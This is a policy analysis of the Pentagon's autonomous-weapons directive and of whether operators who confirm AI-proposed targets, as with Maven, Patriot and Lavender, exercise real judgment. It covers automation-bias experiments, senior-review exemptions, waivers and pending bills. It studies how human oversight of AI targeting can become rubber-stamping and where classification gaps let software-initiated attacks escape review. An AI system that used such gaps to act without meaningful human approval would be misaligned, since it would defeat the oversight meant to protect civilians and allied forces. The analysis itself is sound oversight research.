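Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover mission-planning software.

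### Other rules for choosing targets

Other rules still apply to software that the directive doesn't cover. The law of war applies to any attack, regardless of what suggested the target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, described a 230-page manual that sets procedures for identifying and approving targets and warns of the consequences of carelessness. U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction issued in June, assigns responsibilities for developing targets in Air Force units. The AI principles that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020, which aren't limited to weapons, also require the department's AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them.

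Officials add that people still make the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to CNN. Retired Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman told the news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, unlike the United States, are trying to replace people with AI.

This reply is convincing about who is responsible and how staffs should vet a target. A building that Maven proposes should go through the same checks as one that an analyst finds. A Maven target may get more human attention than a vehicle on a drone operator's screen, because several people with different jobs can examine it before anyone fires.

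The reply is weaker on the software itself. Vetting procedures govern what people do with a proposed target, whereas the directive also sets conditions on a machine's design before anyone relies on it. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the kill chain. The AI principles come closest to a design rule, but they are far more general than the directive's requirements. Vetting procedures also depend on staffs having time to follow them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

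Human Rights Watch (2026) worries that the standard of civilian protection will gradually decline as militaries substitute probabilities for judgments that the law requires people to make. It wants each state to explain in its doctrine how it will maintain that standard when it uses AI.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine for commanders and their staffs, but the new version isn't public. The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Bloomberg reported on June 25, 2026 that the department had approved the new version in April without announcing it. Wondrasek's summary of the story quotes a passage from the new version about "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the doctrine describes as an evolution from today's systems with a human in the loop.

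Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine has already moved people from starting strikes to monitoring them, but other reports on the same doctrine don't support that. The headline of Newsquawk's *US Pentagon sees a broader role of AI for setting military targets* (2026) places the broader role "in the future". The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) says the doctrine envisages a possible transition, but stresses that humans initiate actions under current rules. Sputnik is a poor source on the US military, but it has no obvious reason to make the Pentagon sound more cautious. Most likely, the doctrine describes where targeting may go and doesn't yet authorize it.

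The text also reportedly warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. According to Wondrasek, it offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them. A Joint Staff spokesperson quoted by Sputnik attributed the revision to a study that took several years.

Official sources confirm only other parts of the revision. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service's May 1 targeting publication adopted updates from the joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements on reducing civilian harm. Its summary of that publication doesn't mention AI, though its summary of another new publication does. Senior officers have been more open about AI's future role in targeting. According to SecurityWeek, Admiral Bradley, who oversees special operations forces, said he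 can imagine AI determining what to hit once people have confidence in it.

The exclusion for non-weapons would have an odd result if software started attacks while a person only monitored them. Suppose Maven chose a building and sent the coordinates straight to a launcher, which fired unless an officer objected. The missile wouldn't be semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the building. Taken separately, neither the missile nor Maven would be an autonomous weapon system, because the missile didn't select the building and the directive excludes the software that did.

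It makes sense to treat software that can trigger a weapon as part of that weapon system. The current UN draft, as Sari quotes it, similarly defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". The directive has no comparable phrase and relies on the Pentagon's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". If software that can trigger a weapon is treated as part of the system, Maven stays outside the directive only as long as a person has to act between its proposal and the launch.

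## Whether confirming operators exercise judgment

Requiring an operator to approve a machine's proposed target before launch makes a difference only if the operator sometimes refuses. Defenders of the semi-autonomous label expect cueing to free operators' time for judgment, while critics expect operators to approve whatever appears on the screen. Testing these predictions requires knowing how often operators reject wrong cues and what evidence they have when they do. Experiments have measured rejection rates, though rarely with soldiers, and the more realistic evidence from the field includes few figures.

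### One detector, three operators

Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are valid targets. Its detector flags 45 of the valid targets and 19 of the other 950 vehicles, so the operator sees 64 cues. The table shows the results for three different operators.

| Operator | Valid cues accepted | Wrong cues accepted | Share of attacks that are wrong | Valid targets left alone |
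|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 45 of 45 | 19 of 19 | 30 percent | 5 of 50 |
| Checks each cue | 43 of 45 | 4 of 19 | 8.5 percent | 7 of 50 |
| Distrusts the detector | 25 of 45 | 1 of 19 | 4 percent | 25 of 50 |

The directive classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous in all three cases, because an operator selected every vehicle that the drone attacked. The operator who checks each cue rejects 15 of the 19 wrong ones (79 percent), while the one who accepts every cue rejects none. The distrustful operator makes the fewest wrong attacks but also rejects many of the detector's correct cues.

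### Advice about aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task close to target identification. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds without time pressure, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and couldn't see all of the aircraft clearly. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

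Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI apparently made people more willing to defer to it. If so, giving military operators a short course on a new detector could have the same effect.

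However, these rates measure how often participants changed an answer, which is the right response to good advice. Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct out of five in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets, who more closely resemble the Pentagon's operators than the earlier participants did. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

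The model they fitted predicts that when the algorithm was wrong, a cadet would switch to its answer 8.3 percent of the time and a member of the public 18.2 percent. These figures somewhat understate the algorithm's influence, because people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice could not switch to it. During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate, cadets who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about one time in ten, and members of the public about one time in three. At those rates, about two of the 19 wrong cues in the example would get past cadets, and about six would get past members of the public.

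This is the best evidence so far for the defenders. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Relying on the description is sensible if it is accurate, but a service that oversold its detector would mislead such operators more than people who ignore the description.

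The cause of the cadets' advantage is uncertain. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores and background in AI. They suggest that military training explains it but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed theirs. The cadets also answered a questionnaire for a little course credit, in conditions unlike those a crew faces under fire.

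### Seeing the box first

Participants in the aircraft experiments made up their own minds before they saw any advice, whereas a drone operator usually sees the box and label at the same moment as the vehicle and may never form an independent view. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing the machine's answer. If that holds for targets, the cadets' results overstate how well a confirming operator would resist bad advice.

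Wrong advice can also mislead people who are good at a task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. On the type of image that the simulated AI got wrong, unassisted participants made errors 4 percent of the time, compared with 32 to 35 percent for participants who had the AI's help. Individuals varied widely, so the average describes few of them well. A military service could in principle identify which of its operators are more likely to follow wrong advice.

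Laboratory volunteers have little reason to try hard because nothing bad happens when they are wrong, as the face-matching study acknowledges. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks resembling their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

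Operators who confirm targets are trained and doing a real job, so this pattern favors the defenders. But their expertise doesn't protect them completely. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research in which flight crews who received wrong information from automated cues acted on it more often than crews who had only a paper checklist, and talked to each other less before deciding. A second person at the screen may therefore add less checking than expected.

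Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, worked with a co-author to analyze which parts of the Navy's interface for supervising Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles should be automated. Their test of a simple decision aid revealed a potential for automation bias. Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that such aids are especially vulnerable to ethical problems over automation and accountability. The missile experiment behind Sharkey's objection to having software propose a single target appears to come from this work. It supports his concern about wrong recommendations, but supervising missiles in flight is a different task from judging whether a vehicle in a video is a tank.

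### When people trust the machine too little

Operators can also err by rejecting correct machine output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgment.

Their experiment doesn't show that soldiers distrust machines as often as its headline figures suggest. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These are percentages of all rounds with algorithmic advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. Taken literally, the figures would mean that participants rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes many people who had already given the right answer and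 so had nothing to change.

The early history of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, offers a clearer case. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special operators in Somalia disconnected the software because they found it useless. Rejecting it was probably good judgment, since more than half of its detections were wrong even after operators had begun to find it helpful. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

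People can fairly easily distrust an obviously bad detector, but a good one is harder to check because operators learn to stop looking after long runs of correct cues. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A better detector can reduce wrong attacks even when the operator does not check its cues. Suppose an improved detector flags the same 45 valid targets but only two other vehicles. If an operator accepts all 47 cues without looking, about 4 percent of that operator's attacks will be wrong, roughly half the rate of the careful operator with the original detector. The better detector has saved more people than careful checking did, but the operator has contributed nothing to the choice of targets.

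### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These were two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reported on an Army Research Laboratory assessment of how the shootdowns happened.

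The Defense Science Board (2005) compared the incidents with some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Both comparisons are fair, because even a low error rate can produce several errors when friendly flights so greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Similarly, a detector with a low false positive rate still produces many false cues on a road full of civilian trucks.

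The inquiries support much of what critics say about routine approval. The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and wrote that operators had learned to trust the software. Hawley described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but operator training never covered this. The Army's own inquiry criticized that training for relying on rote drills. Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much, because in one sense they did what the Army had taught them.

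Even a more skeptical crew would have had little evidence to check against. The board found that the system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves to radars performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries also lacked good links to other air defense systems, and some had only a weak connection to their own battalion headquarters. CNAS describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

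The Patriot incidents are an imperfect guide to how operators confirm targets in cueing weapons. Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic modes, as Hawley explained in a later report for CNAS (2017), and operating it under a largely automatic protocol is closer to supervising a weapon than to choosing among cued targets. The 18 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often confirming operators err. The point about evidence applies better to cueing weapons, because a drone operator with a cropped video and a label is in much the same position as an isolated Patriot crew.

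Hawley also proposed a stricter test of human control than the directive's. Soldiers must make the final decisions, and "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendations doesn't qualify as effective control. The directive's training rules might have the same effect as his test, but about ten years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still judged Patriot operator training inadequate for complex engagements.

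### What is known about Maven's users

Army exercises provide a rare public comparison of people and target-detection software. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, states that in tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, human analysts identified objects correctly about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, reports that accuracy can drop below 30 percent even in desert, where weather changes the landscape abruptly, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems.

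These numbers come from people and software working separately, whereas a confirming operator checks what the software has found. They suggest that trained analysts who look at the image themselves could catch many of the software's mistakes. If 60 percent means that Maven found 60 of every 100 objects, the numbers also suggest that staff who looked only at its cues would find fewer objects than analysts searching unaided, however careful the staff were. The figures are probably out of date, because CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system has improved dramatically since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024.

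Soldiers examined the image themselves in at least one exercise. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of Bloomberg's account of that exercise, held in North Carolina in 2020. Soldiers were studying satellite images when the program prompted them "to confirm its selection", a decommissioned tank. They decided it was right, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The journalist's wording attributes the selection to the machine, but the soldiers could see the whole image and had some reason to agree.

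In a later, less reassuring account relayed by GZERO Media, Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the system at first, came to favor it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He could see little of why the system had flagged each target. People often mean this kind of case when they talk about rubber-stamping.

Three acceptances in a row prove little, since the careful operator in the 1,000-vehicle example would accept three in a row about 40 percent of the time. It is more worrying that the officer did not know why the machine flagged a target, although this would matter less if he could see the target clearly and had other intelligence about it. Nobody has published how many of the targets he accepted were wrong, which would settle the question.

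Reported speeds are also hard to interpret. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the 2026 campaign against Iran, as saying that people will always make the final decisions but that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. He was talking about whole processes, and software that gathers data in seconds could leave an officer more time to think. CSIS estimates that staff once spent most of their time collecting data, and cites Maven's founding director, who said 3 percent was left for analysis.

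The volume of targets roughly limits how long operators can spend on each one. At its reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day, Maven would produce one about every 17 seconds around the clock. The 18th Airborne ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people. If ten of them were on duty at any time and did nothing but review targets, each would have just under three minutes per target. That could be ample for a tank in open desert but far too little for a building in a city. The real time might be much longer, because 5,000 is a capacity rather than a count of approvals, and a command can add reviewers.

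CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because analysts still validate the AI's labels, but it doesn't report how often they reject wrong ones. In an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that outsiders could judge whether vetting is adequate only if the military disclosed how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. In her reporting in 2023 and 2024, she found people at six points in the decision process. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor.

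Better records could make such disclosure possible. Manson noted that the system tags every piece of data, so investigators should be able to follow a decision afterwards, but a 2024 episode suggests that this doesn't always happen. Computer vision helped narrow down targets for more than 85 US strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, an official told Bloomberg. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian known to have died in strikes that officials acknowledged were AI-assisted. When reporters asked about AI's role, Central Command said it "did not know". His death doesn't show that anyone accepted a false cue, since a strike on a valid target can also kill civilians. But Central Command can't establish how well people checked the software's output without knowing what the software contributed.

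### Reports of brief checks in Israel

The best-known claim about review times comes from Israel, whose forces the directive doesn't govern. In 2024, Israeli journalists reported that officers had sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing a person whom Lavender, a military AI system, had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. Their sources said officers often checked only that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

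Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long checks were probably wrong. Drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Only the Israeli military can document the disputed facts, and neither anonymous sources nor an official denial can settle them. Even if the original reports were accurate, they would describe one force's practice in one war, using software that lists people rather than a weapon that cues vehicles.

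If operators approve cues because they were ordered to, rather than from automation bias, there is a different reason to doubt that confirming a target is selecting it. Suppose a commander orders crews to approve every cue that scores above 0.9. An operator who obeys isn't showing automation bias, because the commander has already decided how many mistakes to tolerate. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to the organization when its procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. But by setting the threshold, the commander has chosen a class of target, much as a person launching an autonomous weapon does, and the operator only taps to confirm. Under the directive's wording, the drone is still semi-autonomous because it needs that tap.

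## What the label decides, and proposals to change it

Whether a drone needs an operator's tap to attack also determines who in the Pentagon has to approve the drone itself. A drone that always needs a tap goes through ordinary acquisition. One that can also attack without a tap needs senior review, meaning two rounds of approval by top officials, unless another exemption applies.

### The flow chart applied to the drone

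The Department of Defense included a one-page flow chart in the 2023 text to help programs work out whether a weapon needs senior review. It has four yes-or-no questions, and a yes to any of them lets the program proceed under normal acquisition rules:

- Does an earlier senior review already cover the weapon, or is it "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system"?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, not people, to defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks?
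- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

The drone in the three-vehicle example attacks only what an operator has tapped, so the answer to the first question is yes. If the Army then orders a second mode, in which a jammed drone picks a vehicle itself, that answer becomes no. The other answers are also no, because the drone carries a warhead and attacks enemy vehicles instead of defending anything. The Army therefore has to submit it for senior review.

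| Version of the drone | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits for a tap | No | It is purely semi-autonomous |
| Waits for a tap, but chooses its own vehicle when jammed | Yes | It has an autonomous mode, and no other exemption applies |
| Intercepts drones that swarm an occupied base, while an operator can stop it | No | The exemption for supervised defense applies |
| Carries a jammer instead of a warhead and disrupts enemy drones by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
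| Has approval to attack armored vehicles by itself, and engineers retrain it to attack people | Yes, again | Its targets differ substantially from those the officials approved |

The chart and the text differ slightly. The text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, whereas the chart exempts any weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. Suppose the Army buys the two-mode drone but orders its units never to switch on the second mode. The chart seems to exempt the drone, since the Army means to use it only with an operator's approval, but the text probably doesn't, because engineers built the second mode to work without approval. The text should prevail, because the directive says only that the chart "can help determine" whether a weapon needs review, and another paragraph expressly requires review for weapons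 with both kinds of mode.

### Reviewers, stages and records

The first review takes place before formal development and the second before fielding. Each requires the approval of three officials. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

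Formal development starts fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B in a major program and after a preliminary design review in other programs. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work. So a laboratory can probably build a drone that chooses its own targets, and fly it on a test range, before anyone asks the three officials for approval. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, even as a prototype, so tests, exercises and experiments don't count.

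At the first review, the officials check designs and plans. For example, they verify that the weapon's logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, they check results, such as whether the weapon has been tested realistically, whether trained operators understand its interface, and whether engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

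The military services submit weapons for review, so the service that wants a weapon first decides whether it needs review. A working group drawn from the offices involved can advise on a weapon's classification, but only if the service asks. Acquisition rules must require a record of any exemption, but the directive doesn't require an official outside the service to sign it or the department to publish it.

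Human Rights Watch wants more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. At the civil society briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fall under the directive, but that he couldn't comment on individual ones.

### Waivers and what Congress learns

Any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A program that receives a waiver must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing and legal review.

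The Secretary must now notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver under the directive, according to AGORA's archive copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The duty also applies under "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't end it by reissuing the directive. The same section added legal reviews to the reports the Pentagon must already send Congress on lethal autonomous weapons.

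The notice rule covers waivers but not exemptions. If the Army uses a waiver to field the two-mode drone quickly, Congress learns within 30 days what the weapon is and why the Army skipped the review. If the Army describes the second mode as a test function and classes the drone as semi-autonomous, it needs no waiver and the committees get no notice. The program's own record may be the only evidence of that decision. Congress is therefore more likely to learn of an openly skipped review than of a doubtful classification. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent, which would require disclosing both kinds of decision.

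### How much the exemption matters

As written, the exemption seems modest, because semi-autonomous weapons are still subject to requirements for testing, operator training, clear interfaces and legal reviews. The review they avoid also seems to be rare. By 2019 the Pentagon had not required it for any weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported in June 2026 that the department had disclosed little about how it applies the process.

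Senior review can affect how engineers design weapons even if few weapons go through it. Program managers have a good reason to keep the operator's tap if doing so avoids two rounds of approval. This incentive may be the label's most useful effect, although no public figures show how many programs it has influenced. The incentive would weaken if a revised directive made senior review quick or routine.

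The exemption matters more once a weapon is in use and engineers begin changing its software. An approved autonomous weapon goes back to the senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially. The tap-only drone is exempt from this review, so if engineers retrain its detector to mark people as well as tanks, the military service has to test the change and review its legality, but no under secretary has to consider whether an operator can tell a fighter from a civilian in a cropped video.

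The remaining duties also depend on offices with limited staff and money. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026 and that the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorized positions in February. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon's operational test office, which evaluates the testing of many weapons, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

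These shortages affect autonomous weapons as well, but those weapons must also pass review by the senior officials. Skipping that review probably matters little for a drone whose operators see a wide picture and have time to refuse. It matters more for a drone that shows one box and a label for two seconds, because the service that wants the drone largely decides whether such a display leaves room for judgment.

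### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year to keep up with AI's capabilities.

The memorandum doesn't mention semi-autonomous weapons, cueing or target selection, though a classified annex due in the same period might. The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command and be consistent with four general policies. One calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could justify a shorter senior review or more exemptions. Another requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and a third keeps commanders accountable. These two could equally be used to argue for strengthening the directive.

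"Controllable" would be a poor substitute for the proviso. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that attacks after ten seconds unless the operator cancels could meet that definition, but it isn't semi-autonomous under the present directive because nobody selected its target. If the drafters replaced "operator control" over the decision to select with the memorandum's term, a weapon might be exempt from senior review even if its operator could only veto an attack.

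No revised directive appears to have come out by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent's December 2 article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), described the Pentagon's latest drone plans without mentioning one. This is only weak evidence, because the article was about a new military command and the Pentagon could have changed the directive without publishing it. The 2023 wording on cueing appears to be the latest available.

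Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the timetable within a week of the order. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an update that significantly weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that allies might respond to such an incident by closing their bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an adversary a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. An adversary could do this with a decoy that gets a high score from a detector. An operator's check could stop that attack only if the operator had a way to recognize the decoy.

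Gallego asked six questions and set a deadline of June 26. In one, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations" from AI software. The current directive appears to exclude that software when it isn't part of a weapon, so a full answer would have to go beyond its text. Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the following week.

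In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite one. The mistake matters now because a revised directive could keep every word about human judgment and still allow more weapons to attack without an operator's approval.

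Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress could usefully pass a law making people central to decisions about force. Republican Senator Mike Rounds doubted that any policy would last long, because new technology could make it outdated within six months. That is a reason to review the directive annually, but it applies to some parts more than others. Testing rules may need frequent changes, while the question of whether an operator chose the target has stayed the same since 2012.

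### The counter-drone memos

Two memos that Hegseth issued in the fall to speed up counter-drone weapons don't appear to change senior review. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the first, dated September 28, covered radio frequencies, safety reviews and permission to run software on military networks. In it, Hegseth told approving officials to treat delays as operational risks.

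Under a corrected version dated November 5, components must now send legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through a counter-drone task force's legal adviser. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version also dropped a sentence saying that a particular deputy general counsel would help coordinate "a fielding review". The memo's footnote attributes the edits to removing references to that lawyer, and neither of Vincent's reports mentions Directive 3000.09, so the deletion is not evidence that the directive's second review was abolished.

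Many counter-drone weapons wouldn't need senior review anyway. A supervised gun that protects an occupied base from a drone swarm is exempt, as is a jammer that affects only equipment. The memos might still influence officials who must review a weapon. Any delay or denial of a counter-drone request must now be recorded as a "risk of inaction", but Hegseth didn't require a record of the risk of approving a request too quickly.

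### Clearer terms or a wider definition

Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July that the directive needs clearer definitions rather than an overhaul. He would keep the three categories. He mainly wants a tighter definition of "specific target group", which would settle whether a swarm may hunt for tanks from a formation that has scattered. He also wants the Pentagon to clarify which weapons belong in each category and how the categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

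Adding examples would be fairly easy, because the under secretary for policy can already issue guidance on implementing the directive, so they wouldn't have to be in the directive itself. An official example in which software proposes one vehicle and an operator presses "yes" would remove the doubt that the 2023 definition of target selection created. It wouldn't settle how much the operator must know before pressing the button, and Tan doesn't propose a minimum.

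Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. They argue that the important decisions are moving from individual drones to the software that assigns targets to hundreds of them, and that a definition centered on the munition misses this software.

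Bondar and Mande's proposal would close one gap in the directive. Software that chose a building and ordered a launcher to fire would count as an autonomous weapon system, even if it ran at a headquarters. The effect on cueing is less clear. If an officer has to approve each target, the software can't complete an attack without human intervention, so it isn't autonomous under the new definition. Bondar and Mande also want the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include software that only proposes targets. But they don't offer a revised definition of "semi-autonomous", so the department would have rules for such software but no obvious category for it.

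They want US forces to start experimenting with autonomy now and regard indefinite caution as a risk in itself. But a wider definition would send more software to the senior reviewers, so faster adoption would depend on those officials having time to review it.

### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee took another approach in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the existing review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish senior review by reissuing the directive. The committee largely adopted a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and its Republican majority accepted the text.

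The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the Coons-Reed bill, would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable.

The committee's text would require covered systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data
- include ways to intervene in or terminate an operation, and a fail-safe for manual control
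- keep records of target-selection data and logic
- comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and department policy

It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The record-keeping requirement could do more for cueing than the other requirements, if the final law covers semi-autonomous weapons. In the three-vehicle example, a useful record would contain the video, the three boxes and their scores, the box the operator tapped, and how long the operator looked. With many such records, investigators could work out how often operators reject wrong cues, a figure nobody has published for weapons in use. But "target selection data and logic" might mean only the detector's data. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator is supposed to select the target, so a log without the operator's actions would omit the selection. Congress could prevent this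 by requiring records of refused cues and of the time operators take to decide.

The drone that loses its link after the tap might not meet the requirement for a way to intervene or terminate, because nobody can call it back. Read strictly, the rule would also exclude many homing missiles, which a committee that wants to maximize autonomy probably didn't intend. A timer or boundary that makes the drone abort without an operator's command might satisfy the requirement, but the bill would be clearer if it said so.

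The bill leaves human judgment largely undefined. The Arms Control Association presents the list above as an attempt to elaborate on the principle, while NOTUS notes that the text doesn't detail what judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair. The list specifies features of the machine, and a weapon could have all of them while its operator approved every cue without examining it. The advocacy group ARI goes further in one respect by proposing a minimum decision time, but that wouldn't guarantee that the operator had any evidence to consider.

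A separate bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, would define "semi-autonomous weapon system" in statute. That definition would be harder to change than the directive's. The Pentagon altered the meaning of "target selection" in 2023 without a public explanation, and it couldn't do that to a definition in law. But a mistake in the statute would also be harder to fix.

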